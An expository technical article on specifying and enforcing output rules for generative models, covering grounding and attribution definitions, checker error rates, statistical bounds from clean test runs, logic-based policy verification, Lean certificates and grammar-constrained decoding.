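# Output invariants in generative models: specifying and enforcing grounding, provenance and safety rules

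## What an output invariant is and how it differs from accuracy

An output invariant is a rule that every output of a generative model must satisfy. Generative models, such as chatbots and image generators, are programs that produce new text, images, sound or video using patterns learned from many examples. For example, a travel agency that uses a model to fill in booking forms needs a real calendar date in every date field. A tenant who asks a chatbot to summarize a lease needs every statement in the summary to be supported by the lease. A company that sells an image generator may have to mark every picture as machine-made.

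Accuracy differs from an invariant because it is an average. A model that answers 94 questions in 100 correctly has an accuracy of 94%, and its makers may be content with that. An invariant must hold for every output, so a single output that breaks the rule is a violation, however good the others are. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, measured the two separately when they tested an assistant for the control room of the Greek electricity grid. Over 590 runs, the assistant completed 93.7% of its tasks. It followed all four of its required rules in every run, including the rule that no action with side effects goes ahead without the operator's approval. In some of the failed runs, it picked the wrong tool or gave an irrelevant answer but still followed the rules.

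An invariant requires a specification that states the rule exactly, an enforcement method that makes outputs comply, and a checker (a program, model or person) that decides whether each output follows the rule. All three fit into a few lines of code for the date field, but even the specification is hard for the lease, because someone has to define what it means for a statement to be based on a document.

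### How a language model produces text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the text into tokens, and the model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, appends it, and repeats the cycle until it picks a token that marks the end. The probabilities come from the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusted to fit existing text. No step in the cycle looks up a document or checks a claim against the world, so the same calculation produces both right and wrong dates.

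Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds documents to the model's input. Engineers cut the source texts into chunks and store each chunk as a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When a question arrives, software fetches the chunks nearest to it and gives them to the model with the question. The model then generates tokens as usual. The retrieved chunks make some tokens more likely but do not rule any out. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that answers from RAG systems can still contain false statements.

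### Grounding and truth

An output is grounded when the given sources support everything it asserts. Whether it is true depends on the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of an article about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2019. Extended slightly, this example can illustrate all four combinations of grounded or ungrounded and true or false.

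| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The summary gives 2019 as the year of approval, in line with the article. | Another article misprints the year as 2009, and its summary faithfully repeats 2009. |
| Ungrounded | The summary adds that Merck makes the vaccine, a fact missing from the article. | The summary has the FDA rejecting the vaccine. |

The summary with the misprinted year follows the grounding rule but misleads its reader. The rule also forbids some true and informative sentences, such as the remark about Merck, because a reader who has only the article cannot tell them from invented ones. Excluding them lets people check every remaining sentence against a known text.

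Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference into formulas. Let R be a reference text and a an answer made up of claims c, and write R ⊨ c when R provides enough evidence for c. Then:

- the answer fails on grounding if it has at least one claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold;
- the answer fails on truth if it has at least one claim c that R contradicts, or that is specific, checkable and false.

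A correct answer with nothing added meets both criteria, grounding and truth. A wrong answer fails both, as does a correct answer with a false detail added. A correct answer with a true detail that is not in the reference fails only on grounding. If the reference itself is wrong, a claim copied from it passes on grounding but fails on truth.

Much of the literature uses "hallucination" both for text that is inconsistent with the user's input or the training data and for factual errors. *HalluLens* (2025) argues for reserving the term for the first and treating factual error separately. Under this definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated.

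### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021; published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2023) gives the most careful definition of support, called "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS). Its running example is a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, in which a user asks how old he was when it was released and the system replies that he was 25.

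That reply has no fixed meaning on its own, so the definition starts by spelling it out. Rashkin and colleagues borrow the linguists' term *explicature* for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning a sentence has in its context but needs no context to be understood. Here it is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A sentence s, in a context c made up of the preceding conversation and the time, is then attributable if four conditions hold:

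1. The system supplies, along with s, some parts P of a body of sources.
2. A reader can interpret s in its context.
3. The explicature of s is a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that anyone can interpret once the time is fixed.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, ..." followed by the explicature.

Suppose P is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release in November 1968. The paragraph doesn't give Harrison's age, but the reply still passes because the definition allows some reasoning over the source, including arithmetic. How much reasoning it allows is a matter of judgment. One of the paper's borderline cases involves adding the running times of three films to get the length of the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy, which also requires knowing which films belong to the trilogy.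 The generic hearer is an idealization, and real annotators differ in background and expertise.

Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each output in two stages. The annotators first read the output without the source and decided whether they could understand it, since readers who have the source tend to repair unclear sentences without noticing. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the output. Misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail counted as failure. One unsupported stretch failed the whole output, which turns a score for individual sentences into an invariant on whole answers.

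AIS measures whether a source supports a claim. Other measures are needed to assess the quality of the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A real trial may support a sentence about a drug and still be out of date, or concern patients unlike the one who is asking.

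### Three senses of provenance

Provenance means where something came from, and people use the word for three relations that need different evidence.

Anyone can check whether a source supports a claim by reading the two side by side, regardless of where the claim came from. Whether the source produced the claim depends on how the claim arose, specifically on whether the model would have written the same thing without that passage. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that work in several steps with tools and stored notes, shows that a source can do one without the other. A false note in a system's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing, and a citation can support a claim that the model wrote from its parameters, a case that *Cited but Unused* (2026) examines. The survey therefore ranks a model's own citations as the weakest kind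 of provenance record, below records that the surrounding software makes as it runs.

The word also covers the relation between a piece of content and the system that made it, which a mark on a generated picture can record. The mark does not show whether anything in the picture is accurate.

### Where to enforce a rule, and how checkers err

Before generation, developers can train the model on compliant examples, restrict the documents and tools it can use, or refuse a request. Training makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. Restricting access gives a stronger guarantee, because the model cannot use a tool that the software blocks.

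Constrained decoding enforces a formal rule during generation by blocking every token that would break it. For example, if the first digit of a two-digit month is 1, the next digit can only be 0, 1 or 2. This gives an exact guarantee, but only for rules that a program can check on unfinished text. No such program exists for checking whether the lease supports a sentence.

A checker examines the finished output, and software then releases, repairs or withholds it. *The Data Provenance–Parametric Divide in Large Language Models*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, calls for this check on every factual claim. Each claim must have an identifier for evidence that entails it; otherwise the system must abstain (decline to answer). The system can always follow this rule by abstaining, so a compliance figure is of little use without a figure for how often the system gives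 a useful answer.

A checker can pass a violation, which is a miss, or flag a compliant output, which is a false alarm. Suppose 20 outputs in 1,000 break a rule, and a checker misses 10% of violations and flags 5% of compliant outputs. It stops 18 violations and lets 2 through, so the violation rate among released outputs falls from 2% to about 0.2%. It also stops 49 compliant outputs, more than twice the number of violations it catches.

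The numbers of false alarms and misses depend on how the rule is worded. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers from three small models as factually correct or not, then had several LLM judges (language models prompted to do the checking) assess the same answers. When prompted to check whether the reference supported each answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced 381 false alarms and 4 misses. When prompted to check factual correctness, it produced 76 false alarms and 47 misses. The counts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, from 84 false alarms and 43 misses with the first prompt to 54 and 58 with the second. GPT-5.4's 381 verdicts count as false alarms because the human labels were for factual correctness. Many of them would be correct under a grounding rule, but the number is unknown because the experiment had no human labels for grounding.

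### From claims to whole answers

The share of compliant answers can be low even when most claims are supported. If an answer contains 30 claims, each independently supported with probability 0.98, the probability that all 30 are supported is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. About 45% of such answers would therefore contain at least one violation. For 99% of them to comply, the rate per claim would have to rise to about 99.97%.

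Independence is a strong assumption. For the same average violation rate per claim, the share of clean answers could be as high as 98% if all the violations fell in the same few answers, or as low as 40% if they were spread as thinly as possible.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) defines statement-level support as the share of statements that at least one source in the same response supports, and response-level support as the share of responses in which every statement is supported. In the later journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. If statements failed independently at that rate, about half the responses would be fully supported only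 if a typical response had about two statements. Medical answers usually have more, so the failures are probably concentrated in some of the responses.

The gap is wider in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), which compared AI systems' conclusions with Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical evidence. The reviews supported about 61% of the individual facts from OpenAI's o3-deep-research. Across all the systems, 94% to 100% of conclusions contained at least one fact that the reviews did not support. The researchers checked the conclusions against a review they had chosen, not the sources the systems had consulted, so an unsupported fact may well be true.

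### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system goes through n test runs without a violation. Its compliance rate p, the probability that a run keeps the rule, could still be below 100%. If the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% lower bound on compliance:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 99.49% for the Greek grid assistant's 590 clean runs. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many clean trials are needed to exclude a given violation rate at this confidence level.

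| Clean runs | Lower bound on compliance |
|---|---|
| 299 | 99% |
| 590 | 99.49% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |
| 29,956 | 99.99% |

Each additional nine requires ten times as many runs. Even at 99.99% compliance, a service that produces a million outputs a day could break its rule in 100 of them.

The bound means that a system with compliance below it would pass such a test without a violation less than one time in twenty. It is easily misread as a 95% probability that the system complies. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same formula for false alerts from detectors of machine-written text, adds that testers must fix n in advance. Stopping when the results look good requires a different calculation.

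Trials are often not independent in practice, because test writers produce many prompts from a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within it. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample is about 29% of its nominal size. The grid assistant's 590 runs were 118 tasks run five times each. If the repeats added no information, the bound would drop from 99.49% to 97.5%. Mylonas and colleagues restrict their figure to the fixed benchmark under the conditions they tested.

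Inputs in live use can also differ from those in the test. A system with no violations on one population of inputs could have any violation rate on another, unless something links the two. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The prompts in each collection were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries were ordinary traffic, so the comparison does not show how closely the collections resemble real attacks.

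Counting test runs without a violation soon becomes impractical as a way to show that the violation rate is very low. A better argument is based on how the system works. If software refuses every unapproved action, whatever the model proposes, the argument that the rule holds depends on that code, and test runs serve mainly to find bugs in it.

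## Writing the rule down: queries over hospital records and company policies in logic

Software can refuse a bad output only if someone has written down what counts as bad. Developers often write the rule only in the prompt. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agents where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. They graded each rule by what makes it hold. A prompt-only rule is a request to the model. With a code-checked rule, the program tests the reply and rejects or repairs it if it fails. A capability-bound rule holds because the model lacks the means to break it, such as a particular tool. The programs enforced 78% of their rules in code, but 67% of the rules on the prompt itself were prompt-only.

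A check can also test the wrong thing. The coding agent Codewhale runs a reply as Python code if it contains a certain marker. It checks that there is code to run, but not that anyone approved running it. To find such gaps, Weng and colleagues had one AI agent infer the rules each call needed from a description of the call's job, and another extract the rules in the code. Although 82% of the calls had checks both before and after them, only 5.3% met every expected rule. Human reviewers checked the agents' work, but the 5.3% still depends on how strict the first agent's rules were. Runtime tests gave firmer evidence. The researchers triggered 38 of 60 suspected failures, and adding the missing checks in code stopped all 38.

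Researchers at Brown University and Amazon have developed ways to write rules outside the prompt. The Brown group puts them into database queries, and Amazon translates company policies into logic.

### A query over patient records

Databases have long enforced integrity constraints, such as the rule that every order must belong to a customer. Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, extend the idea to queries in which a language model does some of the work. Their main example, from a collaboration with Rhode Island Hospital, searches health records for patients who are likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The query goes through these steps:

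1. The model rewrites the patient's date of birth as YYYY-MM-DD, and a pattern check confirms the format.
2. Ordinary database code computes the patient's age.
3. The model copies the admission physical exam, the lab results and the medical history out of the record.
4. The model summarizes the medical history.
5. The model decides from the age, exam, lab results and history whether sepsis is likely, and the query keeps the patients for whom it is.

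The remaining lines begin with ASSERT and state the rules. The exam, the lab results and the summary must be GROUNDED. The summary must also have fewer than 1,000 characters and leave out test results. The sepsis decision must be SOUND, meaning the reasoning behind it is valid. The medical history has no rule of its own, but the summary's GROUNDED rule covers it, because the system also checks every value from which a grounded value derives.

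The date of birth has no grounding rule. If the record has 03/04/1950, the model may turn it into 3 April or 4 March. Both pass the pattern check, which also accepts 30 February. Lee and colleagues add a default check that each value is relevant to the task, but an LLM judge performs it and might miss a swapped day and month.

GROUNDED has two meanings in this query. For the exam and the lab results, it means the text appears word for word in the record, which a few lines of code can check. Constrained decoding could also enforce this while the model writes. For the summary, it means the text is consistent with the record, which a fact-checking model or an LLM judge has to assess.

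The exact test is reliable but narrow. If the record reads "denies chest pain", the extract "chest pain" passes. A lab result from an earlier admission also passes, even though the query was for the current one. An extract with a harmless change in spacing fails. The consistency test could reject the first two and accept the third, but it can also make mistakes.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) uses a different relation between answer and source. Its software searches for a small part of the input that makes the model give the same answer as it gives on the full text. On seven datasets, the selected text always reproduced the answer, at a cost comparable to the original query. The selected text may still not support the answer, because the test also passes when the model makes the same mistake on both texts.

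### What happens when a rule fails

A query's author can attach RETRY and a number to a rule. The system then runs the model again until the output passes or the retries run out, and it can include the reason for the failure in the new prompt. If the last attempt fails, there are three options:

- CONTINUE passes the faulty value on to the next step.
- IGNORE drops the patient's record from the query.
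- ABORT cancels the whole query.

In the example, the rule against test results in the summary has one retry and then CONTINUE. A summary that breaks the rule twice is therefore still accepted, with a flag for anyone who inspects the results, so the rule is a preference rather than an invariant. IGNORE would make it an invariant, but could drop a patient with sepsis from the list because of a badly written summary that the sepsis decision does not use. With ABORT, one such summary would stop the search for every patient. The choice among these settings is as much a part of the specification as the rule itself.

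Lee and colleagues sort rules into six classes. The table shows what can decide each.

| Class | Example | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | A date has the right format | Code |
| Inclusion or exclusion | A summary leaves out test results | Code for fixed words or patterns, an LLM judge for topics and tone |
| Grounding | Lab results come from the record | Code for copied text, a fact-checking model or LLM judge for summaries |
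| Soundness | The reasoning behind a diagnosis is valid | LLM judge |
| Relevance | The extracted history is medical, not social | LLM judge |
| Assertion | Every web address in a report works | Code or a model, depending on the rule |

Rules can also conflict. A hospital may require a list of a patient's conditions with full details and also forbid personal information. If the dates of diagnosis count as personal information, no output can satisfy both rules, so someone has to rank them or narrow one. Lee and colleagues propose a shared store of rules that would warn rule writers about such conflicts.

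The published paper describes a design and reports no error rates. Lee and colleagues count the checker as fully reliable for rules that code decides. For the other rules, they propose having people label a sample of outputs, then using those labels to compute the checker's misses and false alarms. Some of these rules could move partly into code. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each step of a model's reasoning into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, so that software can test whether the steps fit together. Amazon does something similar with whole policies.

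### How a policy becomes logic

Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon's cloud service for AI applications, test a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues report further tests in a later version of the paper.

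The first stage happens once per policy. Software splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and logical rules. The software then merges variables that mean the same thing, such as two variables for the length of a delay. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. Experts can read the rules in structured English, correct them and test them on sample questions, but this vetting is optional.

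Take a leave policy with two conditions: "Employees may take study leave if they have worked here for at least 12 months and give at least eight weeks' notice." The model might define the variables *months*, *notice* and *leave*, and write:

leave ⇔ (months ≥ 12 ∧ notice ≥ 8)

The symbol ⇔ means "if and only if", and ∧ means "and".

In the second stage, which runs for every answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises P (the facts of the case) and a conclusion C (what the answer claims follows from them). By default, the check goes ahead only if all three translations agree in logical content; otherwise the system reports the translation as ambiguous.

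A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, then checks the answer against the policy rules M. If the premises P contradict M, the verdict is Impossible. Otherwise, the solver looks for a case in which M and P are true but C is false. If none exists, C follows and the verdict is Valid. If C is false in every case in which M and P are true, the verdict is Invalid. If C is true in some of those cases and false in others, the verdict is Satisfiable.

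| Answer | Premises | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have worked here for three years and gave ten weeks' notice, so you can take the leave. | months = 36, notice = 10 | leave | Valid |
| You have worked here for three years, so you can take the leave. | months = 36 | leave | Satisfiable |
| You have worked here for six months and gave ten weeks' notice, so you can take the leave. | months = 6, notice = 10 | leave | Invalid |

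For the second answer, the solver can return two cases, one with ten weeks' notice where leave is granted, and one with two weeks' notice where it is not. The missing condition is the length of notice, and the chatbot can use it to revise its answer.

### What 99% soundness means

Bayless and colleagues at Amazon report that the method's soundness is above 99%. In logic, a sound system never proves anything false, but the team defines soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A checker that rejects every answer therefore has a soundness of 100%.

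An and colleagues tested the checks on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents, of which 377 pairs were valid. The researchers made most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing the claim. They ran each pair three times, for 1,689 decisions, and used the policy rules exactly as the models had produced them. They ran the same test on other checkers, including LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic.

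| Checker | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 179 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Amazon, one translation | 344 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Three LLM judges must agree | 396 | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% |
| LINC | 76 | 1 | 1.3% | 6.6% |

An and colleagues report 99.4% soundness, based on ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions. They chose this measure because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely any request is to end in a wrong approval. A customer who has received an approved answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be wrong, which is about one in 18 (fourth column). The Amazon system made a third as many wrong approvals as the LLM judges, but it approved fewer than half as many answers, so its approvals were only slightly more trustworthy. LINC's approvals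 were more trustworthy, but it could not translate 696 of the 1,689 cases.

The ten errors could also come from as few as four pairs, because each pair was run three times. An and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not reflect the mistakes chatbots make by themselves, because they made the wrong answers by mechanical edits.

A rejected answer can go back to the chatbot with the solver's examples. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%. The same system judged the revisions, so the increase does not show that all the new approvals were right. In another experiment on the 563 pairs, the researchers revised answers up to ten times and looked at 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the documents. Amazon's system approved an answer to one of these questions, and the three LLM judges approved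 answers to nine.

### The risk in translation

The solver draws only conclusions that follow from the formulas it receives, so wrong approvals come from errors in translating the policy or the answer into formulas, apart from cases where the test label is wrong.

The word "if" in the leave policy shows how this can happen. The policy grants leave "if" two conditions hold, and the formula above encodes this as "if and only if". If the translator had written only that the two conditions imply leave, the answer "You have worked here for six months, so you can't take the leave" would be Satisfiable instead of Valid, because the formula would not rule out other ways to qualify. But if another page of the handbook contains an exception, the "if and only if" version is wrong, and the solver would return Valid for refusals that the policy does not allow.

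An and colleagues found exceptions of this kind in Ryanair's refund policy. An early sentence denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. A later section grants refunds to passengers the airline refused to board. The model translated both as strict rules, which contradict each other when the airline turns a passenger away from a flight that then departs. The system therefore labelled the correct answer, that the passenger can get a refund, as Impossible.

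Ambiguous wording can also affect arithmetic. In the paper's example policy for a park, a senior in the low season can pay with discounted credits, and a 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A chatbot tells a visitor with $35.40 that this is not enough. Without credits, the visit costs $35.75. With credits, the visitor spends $32.125 before tax to cover an admission fee of $38.125. Amazon's translation taxes the amount spent, for a total of $35.34, so the chatbot's answer is only Satisfiable. If the tax applied to the admission fee instead, the total would be $35.94 and the answer would be Valid. Both readings of "the final expense" are reasonable, and the solver is correct under each.

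Expert vetting, which took several hours, improved results on the Ryanair policy. On a test of 62 statements and answers, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. However, about two thirds of the test items had already been used during revision of the rules. Only 18 of the 62 items were not valid, so even if all the items had been new, zero wrong approvals would be compatible with a wrong-approval rate of up to about 15% on such items.

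Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, look for translation errors without a correct version to compare against. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a formal tool tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They tested this on two Texas legal codes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. By an automatic measure of whether one text implies another, rules that failed the test changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed. A rule will still pass if the model misreads it the same way twice, and Amazon's comparison of three translations can likewise miss a misreading that the models share.

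*Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, a position paper from August 2026, defends combining a model that translates with a sound checker that verifies, on the grounds that the checker still certifies every step it accepts, whereas a learned judge gives only a probability. This certification applies to the formula, but whether the formula means the same thing as the policy is still a matter of probability or human review.

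### Vague words

An ambiguous sentence has several readings, and an expert can pick one. For example, the Ryanair policy says that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, but doesn't make clear whether this includes those who took the flight anyway. A vague word has one reading but no sharp boundary. If the leave policy asked for "reasonable notice", careful reading would not reveal how many weeks that is.

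There are two ways to express such a word in logic. The company can replace it with a number, such as eight weeks. This makes the rule exact but changes the policy, because an employee with a good excuse for giving only seven weeks' notice no longer qualifies. Or the translator can define a yes-or-no variable called *noticeIsReasonable*. The formula then looks just as exact, but the model that translates each answer has to decide whether the notice was reasonable, and the solver accepts that decision without checking it. Someone reading the rules may not realize that this judgment is made during translation.

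The sepsis query has the same problem, because "likely to have sepsis" could mean a probability of 20% or 80%. A doctor screening patients would want a lower threshold than one prescribing treatment. Lee and colleagues' SOUND rule checks the steps that lead to the decision but leaves the threshold to the model.

### Certificates in Lean

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, explicitly separates proof from judgment. Language models split an answer into claims and assess the evidence for and against each. Lean then verifies what the surrounding software computes from these assessments. Lean is a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, checks mathematical proofs.

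The motivating example is a clinical tool that reports 95% support for a recommendation, even though the drug label it retrieved contradicts its claim that the patient's kidney function is good enough for the drug. A score that counts only support doesn't show this conflict, so Koomullil's system records evidence against a claim separately and blocks the answer when the total weight of the contradicted and disputed claims exceeds a threshold. It can also drop the failed claims, release the rest and log what it dropped.

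Lean can prove that the software added up the weights correctly and applied the threshold, but not that a document contradicts a claim. The design names five such unproved assumptions, including the division into claims and the assessment of support, so that an auditor can see what a certificate depends on. A threshold above zero lets a contradicted claim through if its weight is small enough, so the proof covers a weaker rule than "no contradicted claims".

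In a test on HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require several documents, the system caught all the contradictions that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. A simple measure of text similarity wrongly blocked 26.6% of them when set to catch as many contradictions. These results come from the fifth version of the experiment, which Koomullil ran after revising the hypotheses.

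In a second test, gaps in the specification let unsafe actions through. Koomullil had an agent propose unsafe actions in an isolated test system, where a Lean-checked gate controlled access to the files. The gate stopped 67% of them, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. The other third got through because the rules lacked the clauses that would have excluded them. The guarantees of *LEANGUARD* (2026), another Lean-based gate for agents' actions, likewise hold only relative to the written policy and the trusted inputs.

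### No claim without evidence

The position paper *The Data Provenance–Parametric Divide in Large Language Models* proposes withholding every atomic claim that is not entailed by evidence. To enforce this, one part of the system would write the text and a separate part would authorize the facts. The paper also proposes a Parametric Leakage Ratio to measure how much factual output bypasses this rule.

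To apply the rule, someone has to decide what an atomic claim is. The sentence "Her kidney function worsened after she started ibuprofen" contains at least three: that she took ibuprofen, that her kidney function worsened, and that the second event followed the first. Most readers will also infer that the drug caused the decline. Suppose the record supports everything except the cause, and leakage is the share of claims without evidence. A checker that ignores the implied cause finds 0 of 3 claims unsupported, a leakage of 0%. One that includes it finds 1 of 4 (25%), and one that treats the whole sentence as a single claim finds 1 of 1 (100%).

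Entailment raises a similar difficulty. The record may contain only two blood tests, showing creatinine at 0.9 before the drug and 1.6 after it. A doctor would accept this as evidence of worse kidney function, because healthy kidneys remove creatinine from the blood. In strict logic, the numbers entail nothing about kidneys until someone adds that medical fact as a premise. The model has learned the fact in training, but under the position paper's proposal, a model's parameters don't count as a witness. The system would have to retrieve a textbook passage for this fact and for any other background knowledge a reader would normally supply. Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test is more lenient than strict entailment.

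How much a system must withhold depends on whether it removes individual claims or whole answers. If each answer has 30 claims and 98% of claims are supported, removing the unsupported claims loses only 2% of the content, while withholding every answer that contains one loses 45% of the answers. Real losses can be far larger. By Wu and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o with web search would lose about 30% of its statements. Amazon's check, which requires logical entailment of whole conclusions, failed to approve 85% of the valid answers in its main test and more than half of the valid answers about the vetted Ryanair policy.

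Removing individual claims keeps more of the text but can change its message. Suppose an answer says that a drug lowers blood pressure and that pregnant women should not take it, but the retrieved documents support only the first claim. If the system deletes the warning, everything left is supported, but a pregnant reader is worse off than if the system had broken the rule and kept the warning.

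## Enforcing form during generation: schemas, citation labels and quotations

When a rule concerns only the form of the output, software can prevent violations while the model writes, a method called constrained decoding. This avoids having to remove claims from a finished answer, which can change its message, or withhold the whole answer, which wastes it. Companies use constrained decoding mainly to get output that other programs can read, but it can also stop a model from citing documents that don't exist.

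### One token at a time

Most of these rules concern JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data as named fields. A JSON schema lists the fields an output must have and the values each can take. A schema for a hotel booking might require a "nights" field containing a whole number from 1 to 14 and a "room" field containing either "single" or "double".

Before generation starts, software compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states with a list of the characters that can follow in each. After the text `{"nights": 1`, for example, the next character can be a comma or a digit from 0 to 4. Formats that allow brackets inside brackets also need a record of which brackets are still open. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the loop that follows:

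1. The software updates the automaton's state with the latest token.
2. It works out which tokens could come next. A token can have several characters, so the software has to follow each candidate through the automaton.
3. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
4. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero (this is called masking) and divides the others by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
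5. It picks a token from the new probabilities. The end marker is available only when the output is complete.

If p(t) is the model's probability for a permitted token t, and Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens, the new probability of t is p(t)/Z.

Suppose a guest asks for 18 nights. After `{"nights": 1`, the model gives the digit 8 a probability of 60%, the digit 2 a probability of 30% and the comma 10%. The mask removes the 8 because 18 is over the limit. This raises the probability of a 12-night stay to 75% and of a one-night stay to 25%, so the model will produce a valid booking for the wrong number of nights.

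Constrained decoding guarantees that a program can parse every finished output as the specified format, but not that the values are right or that the output is finished. Services limit the number of tokens per answer, and an output that reaches the limit may lack its closing bracket. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had a small open model solve school maths problems without a grammar. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59% of the answers were cut off, compared with 0.2% at 1,024 tokens. A grammar doesn't prevent this, because a text field can go on indefinitely without breaking any rule. When Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, switched on grammar enforcement for six open models, the share of valid outputs rose from 56% to 92%. Cut-off answers are a likely reason for the remaining 8%.

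### How masking changes the odds

Masking checks only the next token, which can distort the probabilities of whole outputs. Suppose a model writes A first with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The grammar allows only x after A, and the model gives x a probability of 0.01 there. The grammar allows only y after B, and the model gives y a probability of 0.9 there.

| Output | Model's probability | Correct share among valid outputs | Share with masking |
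|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| By | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

The correct share of By is 0.09/0.099, or about 91%. But at the first step the mask blocks neither A nor B, since each can begin a valid output, so the software picks A 90% of the time. At the second step the mask removes 99% of the probability the model gave to continuations of A, leaving only x.

About 90% of this model's outputs would be invalid without a mask, and any program that read them would detect the errors. The mask makes every output valid, but if By is the right answer, it has mostly replaced detectable errors with wrong answers in a valid format.

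Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, found this effect in Mixtral, an open model. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. When they added a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit strings that start with 1, just 30% of the strings ended in 1, because every string that began with 0 had to continue as 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses a similar grammar to show the size of the distortion. If a model considers all 17 valid strings equally likely, 00000 should come up once in 17 outputs, but with masking it comes up half the time.

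### Two ways to correct the odds

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards invalid outputs. In the example with A and B, this takes about ten attempts per valid output. For a long program in a strict format, it could take millions.

Park and colleagues' grammar-aligned decoding corrects each choice instead. It multiplies a token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then complete a valid output. That chance is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, so the weights are 0.009 and 0.09, which normalize to the correct 9% and 91%.

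For real outputs, nobody can compute these chances exactly, because there are too many possible continuations. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates them from its own samples. It starts with a chance of 1 for every beginning that the grammar permits, which is the same as ordinary masking. If its first output is Ax, it records that only 1% of the model's probability after A was valid and lowers the weight of A to 0.009. B still has a weight of 0.1, so its share in the next draw rises to 92%. Once the algorithm has also drawn By, B's share settles at the correct 91%.

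ASAp learns slowly on real tasks. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, most of which involved writing short programs. On one problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs, compared with 12 for masking. On another, where the estimates improved slowly, ASAp produced 69, compared with 363 for masking. Even a perfect correction would only restore the model's own probabilities, which helps when the model tends to be right.

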